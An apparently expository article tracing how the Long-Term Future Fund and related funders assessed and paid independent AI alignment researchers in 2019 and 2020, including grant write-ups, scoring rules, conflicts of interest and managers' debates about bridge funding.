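# How funders' judgments of independent alignment researchers changed, 2019 to 2025

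## Who paid independent alignment researchers, and how a grant worked

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend, including systems far more capable than today's. Most of it happens at AI companies, universities and nonprofit research groups. From 2019, a few philanthropic funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), also gave individuals grants to do it. An independent alignment researcher is someone who works on such a grant without an employer, a supervisor or a host institution. Some later writers use "independent" for any work outside the frontier AI companies, which includes many people with salaries and managers.

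The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), a report on one round of grants, lists $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy to develop a mathematical theory of alignment. It also lists $44,668 for Lee Sharkey, who wanted to spend the year before his doctorate working on ways to monitor the internal processes of artificial agents while they run.

Both could in principle have done similar work under another arrangement. An employee of a research organization has a salary, a manager, colleagues who read drafts, and an agenda partly set by others. A doctoral student has a supervisor and several years of security, though often with low pay. The same round included up to $40,000 for an anonymous student whose university salary would not cover a new laptop. A fellow in a hosted programme has a mentor and peers for a fixed period and chooses much of the work. Here, "hosted researcher" means such a fellow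 or anyone with a similar place in an office or organization.

Independent researchers make all their own choices and arrangements, including health insurance and tax. In a public question session that the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) held in December, a grantee living in Brazil said they had consulted a tax lawyer and learned that their grant was exempt. Staff at the charity behind the fund had said that many recipients did pay tax.

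The categories are a little imprecise. A participant in that session argued that a doctoral student who studies alignment in a department with no interest in the subject is more or less independent. A personal grant also does not make its holder independent, since the holder may still work within a university. The fund gave Richard Ngo, for example, up to $150,000 for a three-year doctorate at Cambridge.

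### The two funders

The LTFF was one of several funds on EA Funds, a donation platform that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Donors gave to the fund, and a small committee chose the grants. At the end of 2020 the committee had five volunteers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Bergal became chair in February 2021. In her parting account, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she estimated that the managers worked roughly 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund, on top of their main jobs.

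Her figures for 2020 are 211 applications and 34 grants worth about $1.3 million, or about $38,000 each. Larger institutions later added to the donations. Bergal reported in *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations* that at the end of 2021 the fund received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic fund in this field. The LTFF announced its closure in August 2026. EA Funds, which was launching a successor, put the LTFF's lifetime total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million.

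Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in the period. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Paid staff investigated grants. According to a questioner's summary in the 2020 session, half of a grantmaker's grants needed the agreement of both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy. Another 40% needed a reasonable chance of that agreement, and up to 10% were at the grantmaker's discretion. Habryka said in the same session that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, several times what a single researcher needed for a year.

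That left a gap, which the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) described as its niche. The fund's *September 2020* (2020) explained that individual donors could not easily pay a researcher, since a gift to a private person is usually not tax-deductible, and that large grantmakers did little at this scale. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then housed the fund, had the legal means to turn a deductible donation into a grant to a person.

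The LTFF and Open Philanthropy were never fully separate. By 2023 the LTFF's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy, and EA Funds announced that both sides wanted more separation. When they agreed about independent research, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected funders would be.

### From application form to renewal

Applicants in late 2020 began by filling in an online form. A representative of the fund first told the December session that 30 to 60 minutes was enough to complete it for a well-developed project, then revised the estimate to one to four hours. The representative said that polishing the application beyond that would probably not help.

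A fund manager with relevant knowledge then took the application, read any earlier work by the applicant, and contacted referees or outside experts. Their opinions could matter a great deal. Habryka, who wrote up Kosoy's grant, did not fully understand her research agenda, so he relied on strongly positive references from two research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, and from other independent researchers. Not all of them thought her agenda was the most promising in the field, but nearly all thought it was worth pursuing, and he ended up more excited about this grant than about any other in the round.

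Managers scored applications from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact and negative numbers meant harm. The average score decided the outcome, with a threshold of 2.5, so a majority of managers could be overruled. Scores of 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1, for example, would average 2.6, and the project would be funded even though three of the five managers had scored it below the threshold. With scores of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the average would be 2.4 and the project would be rejected, despite three scores above the threshold. A representative of the fund defended the rule because it let an excited minority carry a grant that most of the committee would not have approved.

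The scores were less exact than they look. In a later exchange about its April 2023 grants, a representative of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) guessed that managers explicitly calculated cost-effectiveness for 5 to 20% of grants. They relied on judgment for the rest. The scores also were not independent of one another, at least under the procedure in *Our grantmaking process*, a later description from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which some LTFF managers also ran. In that process, one investigator assessed and scored the application, and the other managers read the assessment before voting.

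The fund accepted about 15 to 30% of applications, excluding obvious rejections such as a local recycling charity. Bergal said her most common reason for rejecting a plausible project was doubt that it would matter much for the long-term future even if it went well. Less often, she lacked evidence that the applicant could carry it out.

In the first large round of 2019, the managers' choices were formally recommendations, which CEA checked against the legal limits on its spending (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The grantee was paid only after these checks and the paperwork, and later had to send a progress report on how the money had been spent.

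The fund looked closely at a grantee's work only if the grantee applied for a renewal, a further grant judged on what the first one had produced. Otherwise, managers reviewed past grants informally, mostly those that had been controversial or had turned out unusually well or badly. Many grants were too small to justify a full evaluation. Managers also did not systematically forecast what a grant would achieve, so they often had no written expectation to compare with the outcome.

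The fund held renewals to a higher standard than first grants. It practised hits-based giving, which meant backing many projects that would probably fail because a few might succeed greatly. A manager could fund a long shot once and, after seeing a year's evidence, reasonably decline to fund it again. As examples of grantees who met the higher standard, the managers cited Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI risk, and Joe Collman, both first funded in 2019 and renewed in 2020.

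Funders never expected most grantees to return for more money, so a low renewal rate is weak evidence of disappointment. Many grants paid for a one-off project or a change of career. Upskilling grants paid for study or training, and funders expected little or no research from them. Bergal thought that paying a capable person to test their fit for AI safety was a very good use of money, because success might lead to a whole career of research. She set a lower bar for these grants than for research proposals from people she already knew. Bridge funding supported someone until an organization could hire them, so a grantee who took a job when the money ran out had used the grant as intended.

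Under Bergal, the fund replaced its three rounds a year with rolling applications. By 2023, a single manager evaluated most applications and someone else, often the chair, gave them a second look, so the fund's judgment that year could be the view of two people.

### The funding bar

The funding bar is the lowest expected value at which a funder will still make a grant. Suppose ten people each apply for $40,000, and the managers' average scores for them are 4.6, 4.2, 3.9, 3.5, 3.2, 2.9, 2.6, 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3. With $240,000, the fund can pay the top six, which puts the bar at a score of 2.9. Another $40,000 donation would lower the bar to 2.6 and fund the seventh applicant.

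If the budget is halved to $120,000 and every score stays the same, the fund pays three people. It refuses the applicant in fourth place, whose score of 3.5 was comfortably enough before, although no manager thinks less of any applicant. Grants just above or below the funding line are called marginal grants, and they show the effect of the budget most clearly.

The fourth applicant could also lose the grant even if the fund still had the full $240,000. If the managers came to doubt that people do good research alone, they might cut the applicant's score from 3.5 to 2.0. The applicant would then drop to eighth place, and the one who had been seventh would get a grant instead. Or a fellowship might offer the fourth applicant a mentor and a stipend. The managers would think as highly of the work as before, but much of it would now happen without their money, so a grant would achieve less, and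 the applicant might not want it.

A fund might make fewer grants to individuals because it thinks less of independent researchers, because it has less money, or because applicants have better alternatives. These reasons look the same from outside, and they affect each other. A fund short of money has more reason to ask whether an applicant could find a place elsewhere, and a manager who doubts the value of solitary work will be quicker to recommend one.

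The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) generally funded anything above a certain bar without explicitly counting the money it had, one of its managers said in December 2020. It did not rank each round's applications and fund them in order until the money ran out. The fund then had about $315,000, and the manager's median guess was that it could use $2 million over the next year without lowering its standard. A fixed bar works while donations keep up with good applications, and in 2023 they did not. The LTFF's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* showed donors fictional but representative projects that the fund might support at different levels of fundraising.

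### What funders wrote, and what it can hide

Grant write-ups are the richest evidence of a funder's judgment, because in them a named manager explains a decision and often admits doubts. They cover only successful applicants, so they leave out people who narrowly missed. The fund also showed each write-up to the grantee before publication, which probably softened some criticism. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, said in the 2020 session that he thought some of the April 2019 grants had not been good. He would not say which, because a public verdict might harm the recipients.

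Write-ups also became rarer. The fund made its first anonymous grant in November 2020, to the doctoral student with the low salary, and asked an outside researcher, Rohin Shah, to review the decision as a substitute for public scrutiny. Bergal later stopped requiring detailed payout reports, because evaluating applications already overwhelmed the managers, and replaced them with a database of grants. She also let grantees opt out of public reporting. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended went to grants it did not publicly report. She thought access to better grants justified the opt-out, and she may have been right. For anyone tracing opinions about independent researchers, losing the reports is probably worse than missing the 11%, since a database entry lists a name, a sum and a purpose but seldom the reasoning.

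Fund managers' public answers to questions fill part of this gap. The answers are quick and often candid, and in 2020 the managers openly contradicted one another about long-term independent work. But one manager's answer is not fund policy, and a fund that needs donations has a reason to make its next grants look attractive.

Eligibility rules can be misleading evidence of how funders judged independent researchers, because some rules had administrative or legal reasons. EA Funds' undated notice, *Evaluation Process Update*, gave registered charities priority over individuals "for operational reasons" after a pause in grantmaking. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing lead listed grants to individuals among those that were legally complex for CEA, and wrote that he had gradually shaped what he would consider around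 such constraints. He counted some of these grants among the ones that excited him most.

All but one of the grants in the November 2020 round went to individuals, and a participant in the question session asked why. Habryka said he thought much of the work suited independent researchers, but also that other funders already covered established organizations and that the committee was better at evaluating individuals and small projects. A former manager, replying to Bergal in 2023, added that part-time managers didn't have enough time to assess new organizations with large budgets, which pushed the fund towards individuals. The former manager also said that managers relied heavily on their personal networks, so applicants they already knew had a much better chance.

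## The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to individuals in 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund's first large round owed much of its size to an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The donation arrived after the fund had taken applications for about a month in early 2019, and the managers reopened applications for another two weeks. The fund's report on the round, *April 2019* (2019), lists 21 grantees and a total of $875,150.

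Five managers (Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Oliver Habryka, Alex Zhu and Matt Fallshaw) chose among roughly 100 applications. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's forum thread on the round that the managers first scored the applications and argued about them in video calls, but some felt that this favoured grants everyone found vaguely good and nobody was excited about. They then let each manager allocate a share of the budget mostly at their own discretion, unless a colleague objected. The change added one grant and removed another. Habryka also mentioned that he and his colleagues had disagreed in private meetings about how much to give to individuals.

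### What the April money paid for

The count of grants to independent researchers here includes every grant that gave a person time for their own research or self-study. It excludes salaries and stipend top-ups for university posts, as well as money for events, software, videos or staff. By this definition, seven of the April grants qualify, totaling $180,000, or about 21% of the round.

| Grantee | Amount | Work | Written up by |
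|---|---|---|---|
| David Girardo | $30,000 | Mathematical foundations for abstraction and values | Zhu |
| Nikhil Kunapuli | $30,000 | Safety concepts studied in ecosystems and other complex systems | Zhu |
| Anand Srinivasan | $30,000 | Proofs about what a given AI system can represent | Zhu |
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | Thesis research on limiting an agent's effects on the world | Habryka |
| Tegan McCaslin | $30,000 | AI forecasting and strategy | Habryka |
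| Connor Flexman | $20,000 | Research with John Salvatier on passing skills between experts | Habryka |
| Orpheus Lummis | $10,000 | Self-study in machine learning and AI safety | Habryka |

A looser rule would also count the $50,000 that helped pay for Lucius Caviola's postdoctoral post at Harvard, where he planned to study the psychology of effective altruism, raising the share to 26%. A stricter rule, counting only people who were clearly independent alignment researchers, would halve the original share. Turner was a doctoral student, Lummis was preparing to become one, and Flexman and McCaslin worked on subjects outside technical alignment. That leaves Girardo, Kunapuli and Srinivasan, all recommended by Zhu, who received $90,000 in total, about 10% of the round.

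Three organizations received a total of $250,000 in unrestricted grants, about 29% of the money. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, got $150,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Ought, a nonprofit that tests alignment ideas in practical applications, got $50,000 each.

The managers were asking what extra money would change, so those sums don't rank the recipients. Habryka called MIRI one of the most competent teams working on the long-term future, yet he recommended only $50,000 because its finances were sound and he thought more money would achieve less there. CFAR got three times as much, although all its founding staff had left and he doubted that it would stay as good as it had been. It had skipped its usual fundraiser, and he feared that it would have to lay people off without a grant. Wage wrote that Ought had more trouble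 hiring than raising money, and that the grant was partly meant to show what kind of organization the fund would support. For a person with no salary, extra money would often change a great deal.

### The managers' reasons in April

Zhu described his three grantees as doing "deconfusion" research, which means clarifying basic concepts so that later researchers can ask precise questions. Kunapuli, for example, wanted to understand safe exploration, or how a system can try new things without causing a disaster. He planned to look at biology, where he hoped to learn why most mutations kill neither the organism nor its ecosystem, even though both are so intricate that one might expect them to be fragile.

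Srinivasan wanted a framework in which researchers could prove claims about the limits of particular AI systems. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can represent board positions and sequences of moves, but not a plan to take over the world. People can see this intuitively, but their intuitions may fail with stranger systems, especially when competition gives developers a reason to believe that a product is safe. Girardo was using type theory, category theory and theoretical neuroscience to find the basic elements of hierarchical abstraction.

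Zhu gave almost the same reasons for all three grants. He found the research directions promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the person. For Girardo, he also cited a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI. His write-ups named no outside referee for the other two and cited no earlier alignment work by any of the three. Srinivasan had been chief technology officer of a software company that he and Zhu founded together, so Zhu knew his abilities well but was not a neutral judge of them.

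This is weak evidence that the three would produce good research. It makes more sense as a reason to try them out, since Zhu arranged for researchers at MIRI to assess the quality of the work after the fund had paid for it.

Habryka gave more detailed and more unusual reasons for backing Turner. Turner supported himself through his doctorate by teaching and applied for one or more terms of funding so he could concentrate on alignment. He was trying to define mathematically how much an agent changes its environment. With a good definition, a machine built to make paperclips could make a few thousand without drastically changing the world.

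Habryka thought this work very unlikely to make much progress on what he considered the core problems, and various researchers he had talked to agreed. But he admired how Turner had gone about it. Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong, the online forum that Habryka ran. He had started on open problems long before he felt fully prepared, asked for criticism early, and quickly produced new ideas, some of which he was developing with DeepMind's safety team.

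Other alignment researchers whom Habryka trusted were excited about Turner's ideas. Without their support, he wrote, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none, because he would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process, not his research direction, and hoped the fund would support more people who followed a similar path. This is the April report's most enthusiastic passage about a researcher finding their own way into the field, although Turner was a student and had a university's backing.

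McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a small research group that studies AI forecasting, and was looking for somewhere else to work. Habryka had read only a little of her research. He thought it looked promising but said that this was not why he recommended the grant. He argued that people in a poorly paid field have few savings, so when a job doesn't work out, they take whatever brings in money soonest, when they should be learning from what went wrong and trying out other organizations. He also thought it would take fewer resources to help someone who had already earned the community's trust find a new place than to bring in an equally skilled stranger. The grant was in effect bridge funding. If McCaslin came back in six months wanting to continue with solo research, he intended to read her work far more closely before agreeing.

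Habryka had more doubts about Flexman. John Salvatier, who held a grant from another CEA programme, had asked for money to hire Flexman. Habryka chose to fund him directly, so that Flexman could switch to other research if the collaboration disappointed. The two lived in the same group house, and Habryka admitted that he had seen no concrete, externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's judgment and competence. He recommended the grant because he saw a significant chance that Flexman would become an excellent generalist researcher, and he thought the community badly lacked such researchers.

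Habryka was least confident about Lummis, whom he didn't know well and whose references he had not examined in detail. Lummis had used an earlier grant to organize a successful AI safety event and planned to study before starting a doctorate in machine learning. Habryka worried that such students go straight into making AI more capable, which he thought was generally harmful, and he considered giving them time to reflect on safety first a good use of money. The grant was the smallest in the round, and he was comfortable checking it less.

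### The August round

The fund's next round paid out less than half as much as the April round. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists 13 grantees and a total of $415,697. The surprise donation had equalled about four-fifths of the April payout, so the drop is weak evidence that the managers had changed their minds.

By the same counting rule, five of the August grants went to people for their own research or self-study. They total $113,000, or about 27% of the round's money. The rise from 21% is too small to mean much, since a single $30,000 grant made up 7% of the total.

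Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who received $30,000, came closest to meeting the strict definition of an independent alignment researcher. He was using category theory and related mathematics to study self-reference, or how a system can reason about itself. MIRI had already offered him an internship, and the grant was to support about a year and a half of work afterwards, with regular contact and feedback from MIRI's researchers. Zhu had talked with him in some depth and was impressed by his taste in problems. There was better evidence for this grant than for the three April grants, and the work would be more closely supervised.

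Alexander Siegenfeld, then a fifth-year doctoral student in physics at MIT, received $20,000 to develop mathematical descriptions of complex systems at different scales. Benson-Tilsen recommended him too. Siegenfeld planned to publish a paper, and researchers at MIRI would evaluate it to help him decide how to continue.

Stag Lynn's $23,000 grant was for a year of improving his skills, including programming, neuroscience and game theory. He might also build a market-like system for crediting people's charitable work, or serve as an unpaid assistant to someone busy and productive. Zhu did not know which projects Lynn would choose, but thought Lynn would contribute more by developing his abilities this way than by finishing his undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job. This was a strong claim, and Zhu supported it mainly with Lynn's medals in mathematics competitions and his record of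 useful volunteer work.

Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate, asked for money to learn machine learning during and between terms, and received $10,000. He needed computing power and somewhere to live in Oxford during the vacations. Skalse had already co-written a paper on how training can produce an AI system that pursues an objective of its own, which Habryka thought was probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment of the previous year. Skalse therefore had better evidence of research ability than almost anyone else in the two rounds. The fifth grant gave David Manheim $30,000 to research how governments and companies might behave as AI became more powerful.

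Zhu disclosed potential conflicts of interest in three of his four August write-ups. Lynn had been living with him and doing odd jobs when the fund made the grant, so Habryka added his own assessment. Siegenfeld had been Zhu's friend since they were undergraduates. The chief executive of Roam Research, a software company, was a friend and former housemate of Zhu's. In April, Habryka had disclosed that he was technically an employee of CFAR, because it provided operational support to LessWrong. Some other grants also went to recipients within the managers' social circle, but the grants to individuals were the hardest to defend on other grounds, since many of the people had little published work.

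Habryka was slightly less excited about this round than the previous one and estimated, very roughly, that it was 25% less cost-effective. He did not attribute the drop to grants for independent research, and his comments on particular grants suggest other causes. The three grants he said he might not have made by himself went to a professor promoting a new journal format, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge and a productivity coach. Of his own recommendations, he was least sure of the grant to AI Safety Camp, a training programme. He warned readers not to add up his criticisms, because he had many about almost every project he funded and still thought highly of the round overall. He promised to say so if he ever came to believe that the supply of good grants had run out.

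### The objections to the April grants

The April report drew more than 180 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, many of them warm. One reader called the grants a much stronger set than the community could have put together a couple of years earlier, and others praised the detail of Habryka's explanations. The harshest critic objected to about ten recommendations, including Kunapuli's research, and wanted Flexman's project defined far more concretely before anyone funded it.

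The most useful criticism for judging the fund's attitude to individuals concerned a $20,000 grant that the managers recommended for Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor who had burned out and wanted a year to think about rationality and test new projects. CEA did not approve the grant, and a private donor eventually paid instead. One commenter saw value in supporting promising new people trying something out, citing Zhu's grants as an example, but argued that the fund should expect much more concrete evidence from Lee, who had already worked in the field for two years. The commenter added that organizations had a history of lowering their standards for members of the San Francisco Bay Area community and giving them what amounted to sinecures.

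Habryka had already written in his write-up that he was unlikely to recommend another six months of funding for Lee without a relatively exciting new project, and that she should aim to do work valuable enough for people in the community to pay her directly. He and the critic disagreed about whether Lee deserved this grant, but neither thought that someone should keep receiving money without results.

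Another participant tried to tally the complaints and found that several people had raised unresolved doubts about four of the 23 recommendations, together worth $138,000. One was a plan to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to mathematics competitors, and another was a grant to a forecasting website. Judging by their size and description, the other two were Flexman's and Lee's, which people criticized for relying on a manager's confidence in the person without a specific project. By this tally, Flexman's was the only one of the seven grants counted above that drew repeated objections. The lack of objections to Zhu's mathematical projects is weak evidence of approval, because forum readers may have found them too hard to judge.

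The managers' networks caused more concern. Habryka had said that he often rejected applications whose plans seemed good because he didn't have enough time to assess the applicants. He acknowledged that this probably skewed the grants towards people the managers had dealt with before. A commenter replied that knowing a grantmaker, or living near one, should not be a key part of getting a grant.

Habryka answered that he had never interacted directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he had written up. He said a reference from someone he trusted or a record of good judgment in public discussions mattered more than direct contact. Vetting a stranger properly took at least 5 and often 10 extra hours of interviews and reference checks, and he expected the average grant to do more harm than good if the managers skipped that work. Another commenter thought it entirely reasonable for two people to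 spend a month full-time giving away nearly $1 million. Habryka agreed that the field needed more grantmakers but said few people with a good record were free to do the work.

His answer is plausible, and it means the grants are much better evidence of what the managers thought of certain individuals than of what they thought of independent research as a way of working. The same managers might have refused an unknown applicant with an equally good plan because they lacked time.

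When a reader asked about follow-up, Habryka said the managers lacked the time for it except at renewal. He expected many grantees to reapply, however, and thought he would judge their work more carefully with a real decision at stake. But people whose research has failed are probably less likely to reapply, so the fund would learn least about failures, which should change its opinion more than other cases.

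In December 2020, Jonas Vollmer said that some of the April 2019 grants had not been good. His view carries some weight because he advised on that round and had his own column in the scoring spreadsheet. But he named no grants, and two-thirds of the April grants fall outside the count of seven, so it is unclear whether he had any of the seven in mind. Hits-based giving also makes some bad grants almost certain.

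### Trials or careers

The research and study grants whose length was reported were short. Manheim asked for funding for two or three months' work, Turner for one or more terms and Lynn for a year. Gietelink Oldenziel's grant was to last longest, at the equivalent of about $20,000 a year. Lummis and Skalse, who wanted to study, each received $10,000, the smallest grant the fund would make. These grants were an inexpensive way to find out whether someone was good at the work, or to help them become good at it. Most of the grantees had a doctorate, a thesis or, in McCaslin's case, a job to move on to.

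With more money, the fund would probably have made more trial grants of the same kind. After the April round, Habryka told a donor adviser that the next grants down the list would be at most about 20% less valuable than the weakest ones the fund had made. He had a reason to encourage donations, but his answer suggests that the managers still had people they wanted to try.

The managers were less keen on people working without guidance. When Habryka considered AI Safety Camp in August, his biggest concern was that participants got too little feedback from experienced researchers. He described such feedback as one of the most important things for newcomers. The camp put aspiring researchers in teams and had advisers, so someone studying alone at home probably got even less feedback. Zhu's arrangements with MIRI partly solved this problem for his own grantees, and meant that even the most independent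 people in these rounds had an institution looking at their results.

Some forum participants thought the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, was a cheaper way to give people time. It offered people working on effective altruism projects almost free room and board for up to two years, at a cost of about $7,500 per person per year according to one comment. Another commenter suggested that shared costs made it a better source of support between jobs than individual grants. Habryka, a fund manager who liked funding individuals, also favoured paying for the hotel's next year of operation. He liked the safety net it gave people who took risks, but he worried that dedicated people who had been offered neither a job nor a grant would accumulate there and might come to resent the community.

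Zhu and Habryka were enthusiastic about several of these people and about paying for a first attempt. They showed much less enthusiasm for independent research as a permanent occupation. Habryka came closest in his case for Manheim, who already had a doctorate and a record of useful work. Habryka was not excited about the project Manheim had proposed and encouraged him to work on whatever Manheim thought most valuable. He strongly preferred that Manheim have this freedom, but he was comparing it with an unrelated job, such as university teaching, rather than a post at a research organization.

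## The fund managers' disagreement in 2020 and 2021

From 4 to 7 December 2020, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Participants asked whether they wanted people to keep doing research alone, and the managers gave different answers. The fund had just spent about $500,000 in its November round, with all but one of the grants going to individuals. One participant asked why the list included almost no organizations. Another had the opposite worry, that independent researchers would drift back to universities and established groups because the fund seldom seemed to pay them a second or third time.

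The November list is weak evidence of what the managers thought of independent work. As Gleave pointed out, the fund chose from the applications it received, so the mix of grants depended on who applied. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), a report from two rounds earlier, lists $268,200 for three organizations, about half of the total for the grants it lists.

The participant who asked about organizations also noticed that EA Funds' animal welfare fund had just made grants only to organizations. Gleave thought animal welfare was a more mature field. Interest in the long-term future had grown rapidly within a decade, and organizations could not absorb or mentor everyone who wanted to help. In the same Long-Term Future Fund thread, Vollmer added that long-term work involved more research, which often meant paying individual researchers.

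### Gleave's argument for bridge funding

Gleave, an AI researcher and former quantitative trader, had joined the committee that year after a trial in the April round. He publicly expressed more doubt about long-term independent work than any other manager. He wrote that people find it hard to do great work independently. He was still open to funding it, but he wanted a compelling case that no organization would suit the applicant.

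In another answer during the Long-Term Future Fund's session, he said he had a hunch that most independent researchers got less done than they would at an organization. He acknowledged that many of them could not join one, because of where they lived or because the organizations were full.

Gleave thought organizations had huge advantages in structure and mentoring. The only successful ways he had seen of teaching research were forms of apprenticeship, such as a doctorate, a residency or a place on a team with more experienced people. Each experienced researcher could guide only so many newcomers, which limited how fast an organization could grow. He estimated that most AI safety organizations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year and still mentor people adequately, so a group of 20 researchers could hire two to six people a year. More applicants would let the group choose better ones, but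 not necessarily hire more people.

Grants to individuals could partly fill the gap. They gave talented people room to develop while organizations grew, and some of those people might found organizations of their own. A grant could also make someone easier to hire by giving them a year to build a body of work. Gleave thought employers were right to avoid risky candidates, because firing people damages morale, and internships and probation periods take up a lot of supervisors' time. People who might turn out to be either excellent or poor therefore often get no offer.

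Gleave expected that if organizations kept growing at this rate, they would grow faster than the supply of people. His median guess was that this would happen in three to seven years, between the end of 2023 and the end of 2027. He expected the share of the fund's grants going to individuals to decline then. He called this a personal view and said that others on the fund were more excited about independent research as a long-term arrangement.

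Gleave already had a low opinion of long-term solitary work in 2020, but he supported many of the individual grants because the alternatives were scarce. A fall in these grants would therefore not have meant that he had changed his mind.

He also liked a cheaper kind of grant, which topped up the pay of people who already had a place somewhere. If he would happily pay someone $80,000 a year to do a piece of work alone, and a university paid them $50,000 to do it, he thought he should be happy to pay the other $30,000, provided they had a good plan for the money. (The rule is his and the figures are only an illustration.)

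Gleave could be persuaded by published work that he was able to judge. In the April round he recommended $33,000 for Michael Dickens to do independent research on how altruists should invest and whether they should give now or later. Dickens had already published essays on investment, which Gleave could assess from his years in trading. Gleave disagreed with some of the claims but noted that Dickens had openly called them controversial. The essays were much more evidence than the 2019 write-ups gave for some of Zhu's grantees, although Dickens's research was not about alignment.

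### What the growth rates imply

The range from 10 to 30% sounds narrow, but over several years it covers very different futures. This is what would happen to a field that began with 100 research posts:

| Years of growth | Posts at 10% a year | Posts at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 133 | 220 |
| 5 | 161 | 371 |
| 7 | 195 | 627 |

After five years the field would be about 1.6 times its original size at the low rate and about 3.7 times at the high one. Gleave gave no figure for how fast the number of capable applicants was growing, so the forecast of three to seven years was a judgment and doesn't follow from his growth rates.

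He also compared rates of growth, but organizations can grow faster than the supply of people for years before there are enough posts for everyone. Suppose there are 200 capable people for the 100 posts, and the number of people grows by 10% a year while posts grow by 20%. The posts would take about eight years to catch up. So even if Gleave was right about the growth rates, many good researchers could still have needed individual grants long after the date he had in mind.

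In the Long-Term Future Fund's thread, forum participant Ozzie Gooen questioned the growth limit. He thought some organizations could grow much faster if their founders planned for it, for example by doing engineering or data work that didn't require every employee to be a top researcher. He argued that founders had little reason to plan that way, because funding was tight and only one large funder could support them later. Gleave agreed that more large funders would help but thought new research fields were particularly hard to grow. He thought better use of senior researchers' time might at most double the growth rate.

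Gleave suggested that the field could absorb more newcomers through ordinary doctorates. People could study any AI topic under a good supervisor and move to more important work after graduating, though this would take three to five years. Gooen agreed but felt bad about it, because graduate school could be demotivating and in some fields did lasting psychological harm.

### The case for supporting people on their own

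Habryka preferred small grants to individuals, partly for reasons unrelated to how well people worked alone. He told the Long-Term Future Fund's session that much more of the fund's money would go to established organizations if it weren't for Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

He also thought that much of the research suited individuals and small teams. In his view, the field needed many people to explore many different directions. He compared individual grants to academic funding, which often goes to a researcher with a project. Online forums let people publish results, or explain other people's results more clearly, without an organization to support them.

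The comparison with academia helps Habryka's case less than it seems to, because most academics who win a grant also have a department, colleagues and often a salary. Habryka was relying on the forums to provide some of the support that a department would. He ran one of them, LessWrong, so he knew better than most people how much they could provide, but he also had a reason to think well of them.

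The two managers differed most clearly when asked how they would spend a hypothetical $1 billion. Habryka guessed that he would give at least $10 million each to the 20 people doing the best work, so that each could build a support structure around themselves. He would also expand LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and pay researchers who worked mainly there, using peer evaluation to keep them accountable. Gleave would begin with organizations whose leaders he trusted and give them as much as they could plausibly use in ten years. Both stressed that these were rough ideas. Both wanted researchers to have more support, but Habryka wanted to build it around the person instead of moving the person into an institution.

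Other managers distrusted institutions more strongly. Gleave reported that some of his colleagues worried about perverse incentives in established organizations, especially universities, and so were more willing to fund independent research. Some even thought independent researchers tended to be more productive, because academic and industry labs rewarded the wrong things. He didn't say which managers held these views. He had some sympathy with the complaint, because he thought many think tanks and academic centres kept themselves going by trading in prestige.

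Nobody in the session had data on whether people did better work alone or in organizations, so the managers relied on intuition about this when they voted. Gleave wanted to understand the trade-off better. He expected that useful research already existed, such as case studies of major breakthroughs, but doubted it would give a definitive answer.

### Too few posts

Linda Linsefors, another participant in the Long-Term Future Fund's thread, objected to Gleave's wish for proof that no organization would suit the applicant. She wrote that all entry-level jobs in AI safety were very competitive, so failing to get one was not a strong sign that someone could not have done well there. Bergal agreed and said this was one reason she was excited at the time about funding independent work.

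Gleave also largely agreed. He often saw extremely talented people fail to get into AI doctoral programmes that he was sure would have accepted them a few years earlier. He was happy to pay people who did not quite meet the hiring standard yet but probably would within a few years. He did not want a large fraction of the field to work independently in the long term. If organizations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster. Bergal accepted his description of the fund as partly a bridge. They disagreed much less about whom to fund that year than about what should happen to those people afterwards.

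Gleave said he might change his mind if flourishing communities formed among independent researchers. He credited LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, with providing infrastructure. But he thought working independently was still much worse than a job at an organization, especially for anyone who might later want a conventional career.

Linsefors answered that the idea had already worked. The founders of the existing AI safety organizations had no AI safety mentors, and independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. She described an organization as a "crystalized collaboration" of people who had previously worked independently. She also doubted that organizations would keep up with the field. She argued that fierce competition for jobs was unhealthy because it would push people to do whatever helped their careers, and she thought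 a looser structure based on personal connections could grow more flexibly.

The founders' example shows that some people can do important work without mentors, but not how many, because nobody counts the people who tried to start something at the same time and gave up. Gleave's claim was about what usually happens, so both could be right. Rare successes matter a lot to a fund practising hits-based giving, but the fund still has to guess which applicants resemble the founders.

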